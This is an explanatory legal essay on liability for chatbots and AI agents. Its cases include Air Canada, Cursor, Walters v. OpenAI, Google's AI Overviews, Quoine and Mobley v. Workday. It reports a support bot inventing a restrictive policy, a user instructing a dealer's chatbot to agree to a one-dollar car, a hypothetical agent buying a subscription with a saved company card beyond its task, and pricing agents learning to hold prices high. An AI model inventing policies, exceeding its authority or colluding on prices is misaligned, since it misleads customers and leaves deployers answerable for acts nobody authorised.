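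Air Canada's contract terms might have helped it more. The airline relied on its tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers, but did not produce the relevant part, and Rivers refused to take its word for what that part said. A colleague quoted in Daly's (2024) reply in the same email discussion wondered whether the airline meant an entire-agreement clause, under which only the written contract counts, and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada.

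If another company had built the chatbot, Air Canada could have tried to bring that supplier into the case, but it would have needed to show where the false answer came from. The supplier would have a good defence if an airline employee had typed in the wrong policy, and a much weaker one if its software had contradicted a correct page the airline had given it. Moffatt could still have collected from the airline, and the two companies could have divided the loss. Few companies would go to that trouble over $812, but if a thousand passengers had received the same answer and lost the same amount, the damages would have come to about $650,000.

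### A clinic whose chatbot invented qualifications

A German court has since dealt more fully with a company that disputed responsibility for its chatbot. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) describes a cosmetic surgery clinic whose website used an AI chatbot to book appointments and handle enquiries. When asked about the clinic's two managing directors, the chatbot called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither doctor held. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop making such statements.

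A consumer association sued the clinic under German unfair competition law, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*. The association argued that the false titles would mislead consumers and that the clinic, as the chatbot's operator, was directly responsible for the chatbot's automatic answers. The clinic replied that the chatbot's statements were not its own. The court disagreed and held that the clinic would be responsible even if it had programmed the chatbot with only correct data, CMS reports.

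The German ruling goes further than the Canadian decision. Evidence of careful preparation might have saved Air Canada from a finding of negligence, but correct data was no defence for the clinic. The remedy was also narrower, because the association wanted the statements to stop. It did not have to find a patient who had chosen the clinic because of the titles and lost money. A patient who wanted compensation would need a different claim. The ruling was not yet final in June 2026, and the court gave permission to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice because the questions about attribution were new.

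### Cursor's invented device policy

Companies often settle such matters without going to court. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that it logged them out when they switched between devices. Those who wrote to support received an email from "Sam", who said this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The email quoted by eWeek called the limit of one device per subscription "a core security feature". Fortune reports that there was no such policy and that Sam was an AI bot.

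The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News within days, and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then wrote on Reddit that the company had no such policy. He apologised and attributed the trouble to the AI inventing the policy and a fault in the program's handling of login sessions, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. Particle.news' short digest, *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations*, adds that the company announced refunds for affected users and began labelling AI-written support replies.

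Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer more than the airline's policy allowed, while Cursor's told subscribers that their plans were more restrictive than they were. A false restriction is harder to sue over, because a subscriber who cancelled over it could perhaps claim part of a subscription fee, which is hardly enough to justify a lawsuit. Cursor had a stronger reason to act because it was losing customers. It corrected the error publicly within about a week, whereas Air Canada admitted its chatbot's error in a private email after almost three months and still refused the refund.

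Publicity played a large part here. Cursor's customers are programmers who read the same forums, and they compared the emails they had received. A retailer's customers might each accept an invented rule and never learn that others had been told the same thing.

### Whether a warning protects the company

Cursor's new labels show customers that software wrote the reply. Many companies also warn that AI can make mistakes, and Business Law Today advises companies, in its account of the Air Canada case, to warn consumers of their tools' limitations. The best-known ruling in which such warnings helped a defendant is *Walters v. OpenAI*, an American defamation case about ChatGPT.

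The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary that accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, according to Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026). Riehl was suspicious and found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters still sued OpenAI in Georgia. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reports that Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial in May 2025, noting that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl about inaccurate output.

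The warnings mattered because a statement is defamatory in Georgia only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. Cason asked what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have thought. Riehl had seen the warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things, and knew that the lawsuit was too recent for that version of ChatGPT to have information about it. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), Riehl also admitted not believing the output.

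OpenAI would have won even without the warnings, because Walters had no evidence of what a careful publisher in its position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make things up. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters also conceded having suffered no actual damages.

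*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a detailed commentary on the order from Eric Goldman's blog, concludes that the case was too weak to show much about when the makers of AI models are liable. It also points out that if general warnings always defeated defamation claims, there would be no point in bringing more such claims.

A year later, a Munich court was much less receptive to a similar argument. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026) concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. The claimants were a German publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026, the AI Overview for that search began by confirming that the shop was known for dubious business practices, then described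 subscription traps and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands.

The summary had apparently mixed up several companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers. The publishers complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process the email and referred them to an online form, which they used. A similar summary appeared on February 10, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

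On May 28, 2026, the court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because the summary evaluated the search results in its own words and, above all, contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google therefore could not rely on the more lenient rules for search engines, which generally have to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The judges added that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages never made the false claims.

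Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court accepted that this might be true but held that a person who makes a statement is not ordinarily excused because others could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The overview's text also contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the summaries would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them if everyone had to check every link.

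### Why OpenAI won and Google lost

The publishers needed to prove much less than Walters did. They asked for an order to stop the statements, and LG München I (2026) explicitly states that fault is irrelevant under the German rule they relied on. Walters wanted damages and had to prove at least negligence. Evidence of OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors therefore mattered in Georgia, while similar evidence from Google would probably have made little difference in Munich.

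The two courts also had different readers in mind. Cason considered one sceptical journalist, Riehl, who had seen repeated warnings and published nothing. The Munich judges considered ordinary users, who might see the accusation after accepting a suggestion from Google's own search box. If Riehl had never used ChatGPT before and had believed the accusation, part of Cason's reasoning would not have applied. A prominent warning above Google's summary would have removed only one of the Munich court's reasons.

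Both companies argued that liability would threaten the technology. Cason accepted that under Walters's theory, anyone operating a language model would be liable for every mistake it made. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the judges found that it had neither explained nor substantiated this claim. They also thought Google could compare its summaries with their source pages.

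The Munich judgment granted a preliminary injunction, which requires less proof than a full trial, and Google announced on June 12 that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). Google said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. There appears to be no ruling on the appeal yet.

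Other German courts have ruled in Google's favour. In a Frankfurt case from September 2025, the judges accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful but dismissed the claim because the summary was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected a perfume maker's complaint about AI summaries that named its brands and linked to sellers of cheaper imitations. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court reasoned that users would see the text as a search format, that it reflected the actual results, and that each statement had a supporting link. The ruling does not contradict the one from Munich, because the Berlin case concerned whether Google had used the trademarks in its own advertising.

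A retailer with a customer-service agent could not easily make the argument that succeeded in Berlin. Its agent answers questions about the retailer's own prices and refunds, and customers have no reason to think the answers come from anyone else. The Munich court stressed that only Google could influence its algorithms, which is not true of a retailer that licenses a model. But the court also relied on Google's choice to introduce the system and offer it to users, and a retailer makes the same choice when it deploys an agent.

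### What a useful warning would have to do

A warning can still help a retailer in a negligence claim, because it affects whether the customer's trust was reasonable. Its wording and position matter. A customer can't tell from "AI can make mistakes" whether a particular answer is wrong. If the agent is right about refunds 98% of the time, she might reasonably believe it despite the warning, especially if the retailer offers no quicker way to check.

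"We accept returns after thirty days only if an employee confirms it by email" is much more useful, because the customer can ask for confirmation before she pays for postage. The retailer then needs an employee to answer, which reduces the savings it hoped for. Linking to the policy is cheaper, but Air Canada's chatbot did that, and Rivers still saw no reason why Moffatt should have trusted the linked page over the chatbot's answer.

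Warnings are a weaker defense against claims by people who never see them. The German publishers had not asked Google anything, and a notice to Google's users could not count as the publishers' consent. At most, a warning might have led fewer readers to believe the accusation. The same would apply if a retailer's agent falsely told customers that a competitor's machines were dangerous.

A notice that answers may be wrong is also poorly suited to an agent that takes actions as well as answering questions. If the retailer's agent cancels the wrong order, the customer has not relied on anything it told her, and she could not have prevented the loss by being careful.

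## Contracts made by software, from a Singapore trading case to a one-dollar car

Air Canada had to pay Jake Moffatt because it had been careless. But if a customer accepts an offer made by a company's software, the company may have to honour that offer no matter how careful the company was. Its best defence may then be that the price was a mistake and the customer knew it.

### An insurer's computer and a late premium

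Companies were trying to disown their computers' decisions long before chatbots. An early American example is *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), in which the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit ruled on a lapsed car insurance policy. Bockhorst had stopped paying his premiums, and his policy ran out in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on October 4, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he mailed a check for six months' premium and told State Farm's local agent about the accident.

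The local agent forwarded the check to the regional office but did not mention the accident or the time he had received the money. Staff there entered the payment into a computer, which automatically issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. on October 4, which was 44 minutes before the accident.

State Farm argued that it had never chosen to cover the accident and that a computer had unavoidably produced the notice. The judges wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and held that State Farm had to honour the policy.

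The legal basis for the ruling was narrower than that line suggests. An adjuster and a claims superintendent knew about the accident by October 6, four days before the notice went out, but State Farm did not tell Bockhorst that he lacked cover until November 18. The court held that the company had waived its right to refuse him cover, meaning it gave up the right while knowing the facts. The case is therefore less helpful to a customer when nobody at the company knew anything that should have stopped the computer, as is usual when an AI agent handles a chat alone.

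### What the statutes settle

Congress dealt with part of this problem in the E-SIGN Act of 2000, a federal law on electronic signatures and contracts. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing its actions at the time. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks this definition is broad enough to include modern AI agents. Under the Act, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not specify when an action is attributable, so the courts have to decide.

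State law is more detailed. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under it, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent by doing something she is free to refuse, such as clicking "buy", if she has reason to know that this will complete the deal. An electronic record is attributable to a person if it was her act, and the official commentary treats her electronic agent's actions as her own because the agent is her tool.

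The same statute also protects people who make errors when dealing with software. Suppose a customer wants one $400 espresso machine but types "11", and the retailer's agent charges her $4,400 and ships the order without asking her to confirm it. She can cancel if she promptly tells the retailer about the error, takes reasonable steps to return the machines and has not used or benefited from them. If the agent had asked "Eleven machines for $4,400, is that right?" and she had said yes, she would not have this protection, because she would have had a chance to correct the error.

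The retailer cannot use that rule if its own agent quotes the wrong price. The Act leaves such errors to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts model statutes for countries to adopt, went further on attribution in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). The two parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing what an automated system does. Without such an agreement, the system's actions are attributed to the person who uses it to carry them out. In our example, that is the retailer, not its supplier. The retailer cannot escape attribution merely because the result was unexpected.

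The model law also has a rule for surprising results, which countries can adopt or leave out. The other side cannot rely on an automated action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. A customer could therefore hold the retailer to an odd but believable offer, though not to an obvious malfunction. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

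### Ether at 250 times the market rate

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) examines in detail what happens when two programs make an absurd bargain. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing buy and sell orders itself, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to this program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. Nobody was warned, because the alert setting was off.

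Over the next six days the exchange ran short of orders. On the night of April 19, its software calculated from the few remaining orders that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then came from B2C2, an English trading company. B2C2's software had too few orders to calculate a price, so it used a fallback price that its director, Maxime Boonen, had entered in advance. That price was 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

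In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, when the market rate would have brought it about 12. One of the two buyers had only 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange had no way to check whether its customers could pay. At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day, though B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges.

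B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's terms stated that a filled order was irreversible. A page of risk warnings on its website said Quoine could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this page had not become part of the contract. Quoine therefore argued that the trades were invalid because the buyers had been mistaken about the price.

The judges had little trouble finding that the programs had made contracts. Neither side knew in advance that the trades would happen or at what price, but the same had been true in a 2007 English case about software that issued insurance policies within limits set by the insurers. The court held that an insurer that invited brokers to use the software was bound by each policy, even before learning of it. It compared this to an older case about a ticket machine, whose owner makes an offer to customers by setting it up to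 take their money.

The argument about mistake was harder because it depended on what B2C2 knew, and nobody there was watching the trades. In Singapore, one side's mistake makes a contract void at common law only if the mistake concerns a term, such as the price, and the other side actually knew about it. Under the more flexible rules of equity, a court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known about the mistake and acted unconscionably.

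Quoine wanted the court to imagine the buyers and B2C2 meeting on a trading floor just before the trades. Four of the five judges rejected this as artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade through software and had not reserved any right to look at the terms first. The majority asked instead whether Boonen, the programmer, knew or should have known when he entered the fallback price that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They also considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades, because otherwise a programmer could discover a fault on an exchange and leave the software running to profit from it.

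The trial judge found that Boonen had included the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. He had reduced it from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He thought a sale at that price was unlikely, and he did not know about Quoine's problem until after the trades.

The majority also rejected Quoine's defence for another reason. In its view, the buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was a mistake about the circumstances rather than about a term of the contract. The majority therefore upheld the finding that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. After a sharp rise in the price of bitcoin, the trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself, so B2C2 was left with a claim for damages.

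The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought any human who saw the trades would have known something had gone badly wrong, and that honourable and reasonable traders would take for granted that such trades could be undone. B2C2's email supports him, since the company sent it as soon as someone there looked at the trades.

The majority's rule gives traders certainty, which is valuable when a buyer may have resold the goods within minutes. But it also sometimes lets a company keep a bargain because its software made the trade while its staff were asleep. A human trader who had accepted 10 bitcoin for one ether that night would have found it very hard to deny knowing that the buyer had made a mistake.

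### Who knew, when nobody wrote the price?

The majority could look to the programmer because B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. A court could ask Boonen why he had chosen the number 10.

Suppose our espresso machine retailer uses an AI agent to buy coffee beans. A wholesaler's sales software malfunctions and offers cases worth $180 for $1.80, and the retailer's agent orders 500 of them. If the contract stands, the wholesaler loses $89,100. The wholesaler wants to show that the retailer knew the price was wrong. The manager who set up the agent only told it to find good prices, and the engineers who trained the underlying language model have never heard of the wholesaler. Nobody chose to accept $1.80, so no programmer's reasons can settle whether the retailer knew.

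An engineer can configure many language models to give the same answer to the same input, but the answer would still come from training on huge amounts of text rather than from a person who decided what to do about a price of $1.80. The manager could not predict the order by reading the instructions.

The *Quoine* test would still work in some cases. If the manager had told the agent to search for pricing errors and buy before anyone corrected them, the retailer would have planned to exploit mistakes. The same would be true if an employee noticed the first ten cheap orders and let the agent place the rest. But in the ordinary case, a court that looks only for a person with knowledge may find nobody.

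The agent's records might contain a sentence such as "This price is probably an error, so I should order quickly." The wholesaler would want to treat that as the retailer's knowledge. It is unclear whether a court would agree, because the *Quoine* majority looked at human states of mind, and a model's account of its reasons can be unreliable. Mance's approach avoids this because the wholesaler would need to show only what a reasonable buyer would have realised on seeing the price. His approach therefore seems better suited to language models, although it gives automated traders less certainty.

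### The one-dollar car

The test is much easier to apply when a person deals with a company's AI, because the court can ask what that person knew. In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, tried the chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. He told it to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV that costs more than $50,000, and said his budget was one dollar. The chatbot agreed and called its reply a legally binding offer. Bakke posted screenshots, which spread widely. He did not get the car, and no court has ruled on the exchange.

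If Bakke had sued, he would first have had to show that the dealer had given the chatbot authority to make the sale. Probably nobody at the dealership had authorised it to sell cars at any price, let alone for a dollar. To show apparent authority, Bakke could point to the dealer's logo on the website, but the chatbot had called the offer binding because he told it to. Most people also know that a car salesperson usually needs a manager's approval for a large discount.

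Even if the chatbot had been authorised, it would probably not have created a contract here, because an offer counts only if a reasonable person would take it seriously. In 1999 an American court applied this rule to reject a man's claim to a Harrier fighter jet that Pepsi had shown as a prize in a humorous commercial. Since Bakke had written half of the chatbot's offer himself, he had even more reason to know that it was not serious.

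If a contract did form, the dealer could ask to cancel it for mistake. American courts generally allow this when one side was wrong about something basic to the bargain, the error matters a great deal, that side did not take on the risk of it, and the other side had reason to know. A court can find that someone knew about a mistake even if they never admitted it. In 2005 the Singapore Court of Appeal refused to enforce sales to six people who had ordered 1,606 laser printers from an online shop that had accidentally listed them at S$66 each instead of S$3,854. It found that the buyers had known the price was wrong.

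Courts do not normally check whether a price is fair, and people sometimes sell cars to relatives for a dollar, so the dealer could not win simply by pointing out that a dollar is too little for a Tahoe. The low price helps the dealer mainly because it shows Bakke must have known that the dealer did not mean to sell the car for a dollar.

### Discounts that a customer could believe

The dispute would be more difficult if the retailer's AI agent offered the $400 espresso machine for $340 to a customer who had not tried to trick it. Shops often take 15% off, so she would have no particular reason to suspect an error. She could also fairly argue that the retailer accepted the risk of a wrong price when it chose to let software quote prices. If she accepted the offer and the agent confirmed the sale, the retailer would probably have to honour it.

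A larger error might still excuse the retailer, even if the customer was honest. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper had mistakenly advertised a dealer's used Jaguar for $25,995. The dealer had paid $35,000 for the car and meant to ask $37,995. Brian Donovan did not know about the mistake when he came to buy the car. California's Supreme Court held that he had accepted a valid offer, but it allowed the dealer to cancel the contract because the price was 32% too low and holding the dealer to it would be unconscionable.

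It is uncertain whether a court would be as lenient with a company whose chatbot invented the price. The Jaguar dealer's error came from an ordinary misprint, and the court did not think the dealer had accepted the risk of such an error. A company that knows its AI sometimes invents prices and still lets it close sales seems more likely to have accepted that risk. At least in Singapore, the other side could also cite *Quoine*. If the company's only mistaken belief was that its agent would work properly, the other side could argue that this was an assumption about the circumstances, not a mistake about the price.

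If the agent sold 5,000 machines for $60 less than the retailer intended, the retailer would lose $300,000. Yet a court would normally look at each sale separately, and a $60 discount is unlikely to make any of them unconscionable. The retailer might do better against later customers who followed instructions shared online for getting the discount, because they would find it hard to claim that the price had looked genuine.

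A company can avoid much of this uncertainty through its terms of sale. Many online shops state that an order is only an offer from the customer, which the shop accepts when it ships the goods. This would give the retailer time to catch a wrong price. But the customer has to agree to the term before or during the purchase. Quoine's cancellation rule failed because it was on a page outside the contract. The retailer's agent should also not tell the customer "Your order is accepted" before the goods ship, because that would contradict the terms.

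### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, warned investors in the prospectus for its stock market debut that customers and users might bring claims over the actions of rogue agents, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company also considered it uncertain whether and when an agent's action can legally bind the person or organisation that deployed it.

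The statement is evidence that Anthropic's lawyers regard the question as open, but it does not mean they expect deployers to escape contracts made by their agents. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose risks, and a long list helps protect them if something goes wrong. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in the filing Anthropic made on October 26 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

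An agent that a company presents to customers as its salesperson raises less doubt than one that is given access to the company's systems for one purpose and uses it for another. Suppose the retailer asks an agent to organise its calendar, and the agent buys a $6,000 scheduling subscription with a company card saved in the browser. The seller received a valid card and a company email address, which could reasonably suggest that the agent had authority to buy. The retailer would reply that it had never presented the agent as a buyer. Neither argument is obviously wrong, and agents that work alone for days in a company's systems will have more chances to cause such disputes.

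Anthropic could face a claim whichever company wins. If the retailer has to pay for the subscription, it may try to recover the $6,000 from the agent's supplier. If the retailer doesn't have to pay, the software seller may seek the money from someone else.

### When both sides send an agent

The same doubts are harder to resolve when the seller also uses an agent, because no person on the seller's side has formed a belief about the buyer's authority. A court would probably ask what a reasonable seller would have concluded from the messages the two agents exchanged.

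Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not whether anyone validly gave it legal authority. A wholesaler might use its own agent to confirm that it is dealing with a retailer's purchasing agent, without knowing that the retailer's manager limited that agent to orders below $5,000. If the agents agree on a $20,000 order, the wholesaler will rely on the confirmed identity and the retailer on the undisclosed limit. Under the usual rules of apparent authority, the wholesaler has the better argument unless something about the order should have made it suspicious.

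Blycha and colleagues propose a public register that would link each agent to a legally responsible person, and software that would check the agent's authority before each act. This could let the wholesaler's agent detect the limit in time. But they are promoting their own system, and they list testing it in practice as an open question.

Agents that negotiate with each other could also break competition law. Suppose two rival retailers buy beans from the same wholesaler, and their purchasing agents agree that neither will pay more than $150 a case. Buyers who agree to keep prices down can break the law, just as sellers who agree to raise them can. In 1948 the US Supreme Court ruled against sugar refiners accused of agreeing on what they would pay farmers for sugar beets.

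American law prohibits competitors from agreeing on prices, so arriving at the same price independently is not in itself illegal. If people do agree on prices, using software to carry out the plan makes little difference. In 2015, a poster seller on Amazon's marketplace pleaded guilty to using pricing algorithms to fix prices with rivals. In the coffee example, however, no person at either retailer agreed to anything.

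The retailers might argue that software cannot conspire, but that would be hard to reconcile with their reliance on contracts that the same agents make with suppliers every day. A court could well decide that if an agent's messages can commit a retailer to buying 500 cases, they can also commit it to a price ceiling. But it might hesitate to impose criminal penalties on a company when no employee knew of the arrangement. Blycha and colleagues raise price-fixing by different companies' agents as a problem without an established answer.

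Agents may also keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. In simulations published in 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple pricing algorithms compete repeatedly as sellers. The algorithms learned to charge more than they would under normal competition and to respond to a rival's price cut with a temporary price war. Sara Fish and colleagues later found that pricing agents built on language models also reached high prices in simulated markets, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected those prices.

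Both experiments involved sellers in simplified markets, so they do not show how often real purchasing agents would hold prices down. But they suggest that banning messages between rivals' agents would not remove the risk. If two purchasing agents learned separately to stop at $150, the wholesaler would have trouble proving an agreement under American law, even though it would lose as much money as if the agents had agreed.

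## Workday's software and the screening of job applicants

Customers who deal with a company's software usually have a chat or an order confirmation showing what it offered them, but a job applicant whom the software filters out may have only a two-line rejection email. Such an email contains no promise to enforce and no false statement to complain about. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in San Francisco, are in that position. They are suing the company that supplied the screening software, with which they have no contract, rather than the employers that turned them down.

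### Derek Mobley's hundred applications

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. According to his complaint, he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's platform to collect and screen applications, and has been rejected every time. One job at Hewlett Packard closely matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for another job, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

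Mobley alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data and that some employers add personality tests on which people with depression or anxiety tend to do worse. The software could infer his race and age from his résumé, which lists Morehouse and a graduation year of 1995. He relies mainly on three federal statutes: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex; the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged forty and over; and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

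No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a lawsuit early, the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim. Mobley sued in February 2023. Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to file a fuller one.

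### How a supplier can count as an employer

Workday argued that the three statutes did not apply to it because it was neither an employer nor an employment agency. Lin disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). All three statutes define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this, and that the rejections in the middle of the night suggested that no person had made the decision.

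The customer with the espresso machine would use agency law to hold the retailer to its AI agent's promise. Mobley wants to hold the agent itself liable, and in his case the agent is Workday the company, not its software. Workday would answer for its own part in the screening, so its liability would not be vicarious.

Most software suppliers would not be agents under this ruling. Lin gave the example of an employer that sorts people by birthdate in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker has no part in choosing whom to hire, so only the employer is responsible. iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, similarly set its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. In 2023 it agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a lawsuit by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). According to Mobley, Workday's tools go further by assessing applicants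 and recommending some over others.

At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a supplier that secretly built its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer conceded that an applicant could sue the employer for intentional discrimination only if the employer knew about this. Lin reasoned that if the supplier could not be liable either, the applicant would apparently have nobody to sue for intentional discrimination.

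Lin rejected Mobley's theory that Workday was an employment agency, because such agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. Mobley may bring that claim again if evidence of intent turns up. A claim that Workday had helped employers break California law failed because Mobley had not identified any employer that discriminated or shown that Workday knew of any discrimination. Lin did not decide whether Workday might also be an "indirect employer", meaning a company that interferes with someone's chances of working for another employer.

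### A disparity that no single rejection reveals

The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. Suppose 1,000 people under forty and 1,000 people aged forty or over apply for similar jobs, and the software recommends 300 of the younger applicants and 180 of the older ones. The older group's selection rate is 18%, which is 0.6 times the younger group's rate of 30%.

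In 1978, American agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths, or 0.8, is generally evidence of a disparity. They wrote it for race, sex and ethnic origin, but people often apply it to age. It is only a first check. If ten people from each group applied and the software chose three younger applicants and two older ones, the ratio would be 0.67, but one different decision would have closed the gap. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

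The applicants must prove that there is a disparity and identify the practice that causes it. The defendant can then try to justify the practice. In a race or sex case, it must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, and the applicants can still win if the employer refused a less discriminatory method that would have worked as well. An age case is easier to defend, because the defendant only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. If the software favoured people who had recently used a particular accounting program, an employer that needed that skill might well succeed. A supplier that could not tell which features of a résumé its model had favoured would find it harder to show that they were reasonable.

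In the example, the software turned down 820 older applicants. At the younger group's rate, it would have turned down 700, or 120 fewer, but nobody can tell which 120 people those are. The error is visible only in the totals, which the applicants cannot see.

Mobley's hundred rejections partly substitute for such totals. Because Workday was the common factor, Lin compared them to one employer rejecting a hundred qualified applicants like Mobley. The rejections were enough to keep the lawsuit going, but they would be weak evidence at trial. If every application had a 2% chance of passing the first screen, about 13 in 100 people who each applied a hundred times would be rejected every time, even without discrimination, so the plaintiffs will need data on many people.

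### Who can join the lawsuit

In February 2025 Mobley asked for permission to notify other older applicants so they could join the age claim. In this kind of group lawsuit, called a collective action, people take part only if they opt in. Lin granted the request that May in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

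The collective covers people aged forty or over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". A person qualifies if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened her application without recommending her, and either the employer received that result or the system rejected her automatically. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin left the two sides to work out whether any rating below "strong" counts as a denied recommendation.

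Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period and that hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin replied that the definition would exclude many of them and that the alleged scale of the discrimination was no reason to keep people uninformed.

She also avoided the difficulty of identifying the 120. An applicant who wants a court to stop the practice does not have to prove that they would have got the job. The injury is having to compete on unequal terms, and the applicant must intend to apply through Workday again. Compensation is harder to get, because it may depend on each applicant's qualifications.

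In July 2025 Lin added people who had been assessed by HiredScore, another screening product, which Workday had acquired. The deadline for joining was March 7, 2026, according to a public notice carried by the radio station KCCR. More than 15,000 people joined.

### Where the case stands in late 2026

The most serious legal threat to the age claim is that a higher court may bar job applicants from bringing it. Two federal appeals courts in other circuits ruled, in 2016 and 2019, that only existing employees can bring disparate impact claims under the age statute. Lin has ruled that applicants can bring them too, most recently on March 6, 2026. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that she refused in July to let Workday take the question to the appeals court immediately. Workday can still appeal later, but a ruling in its favor on this point would not affect the race or sex claims.

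In the same March order, Lin dismissed a disability claim by a woman with asthma and a history of cancer. The employment lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, doubted that screening software could detect either condition. According to HR Dive, the woman amended her complaint to allege that the software could detect medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery, and Lin let the claim proceed in June.

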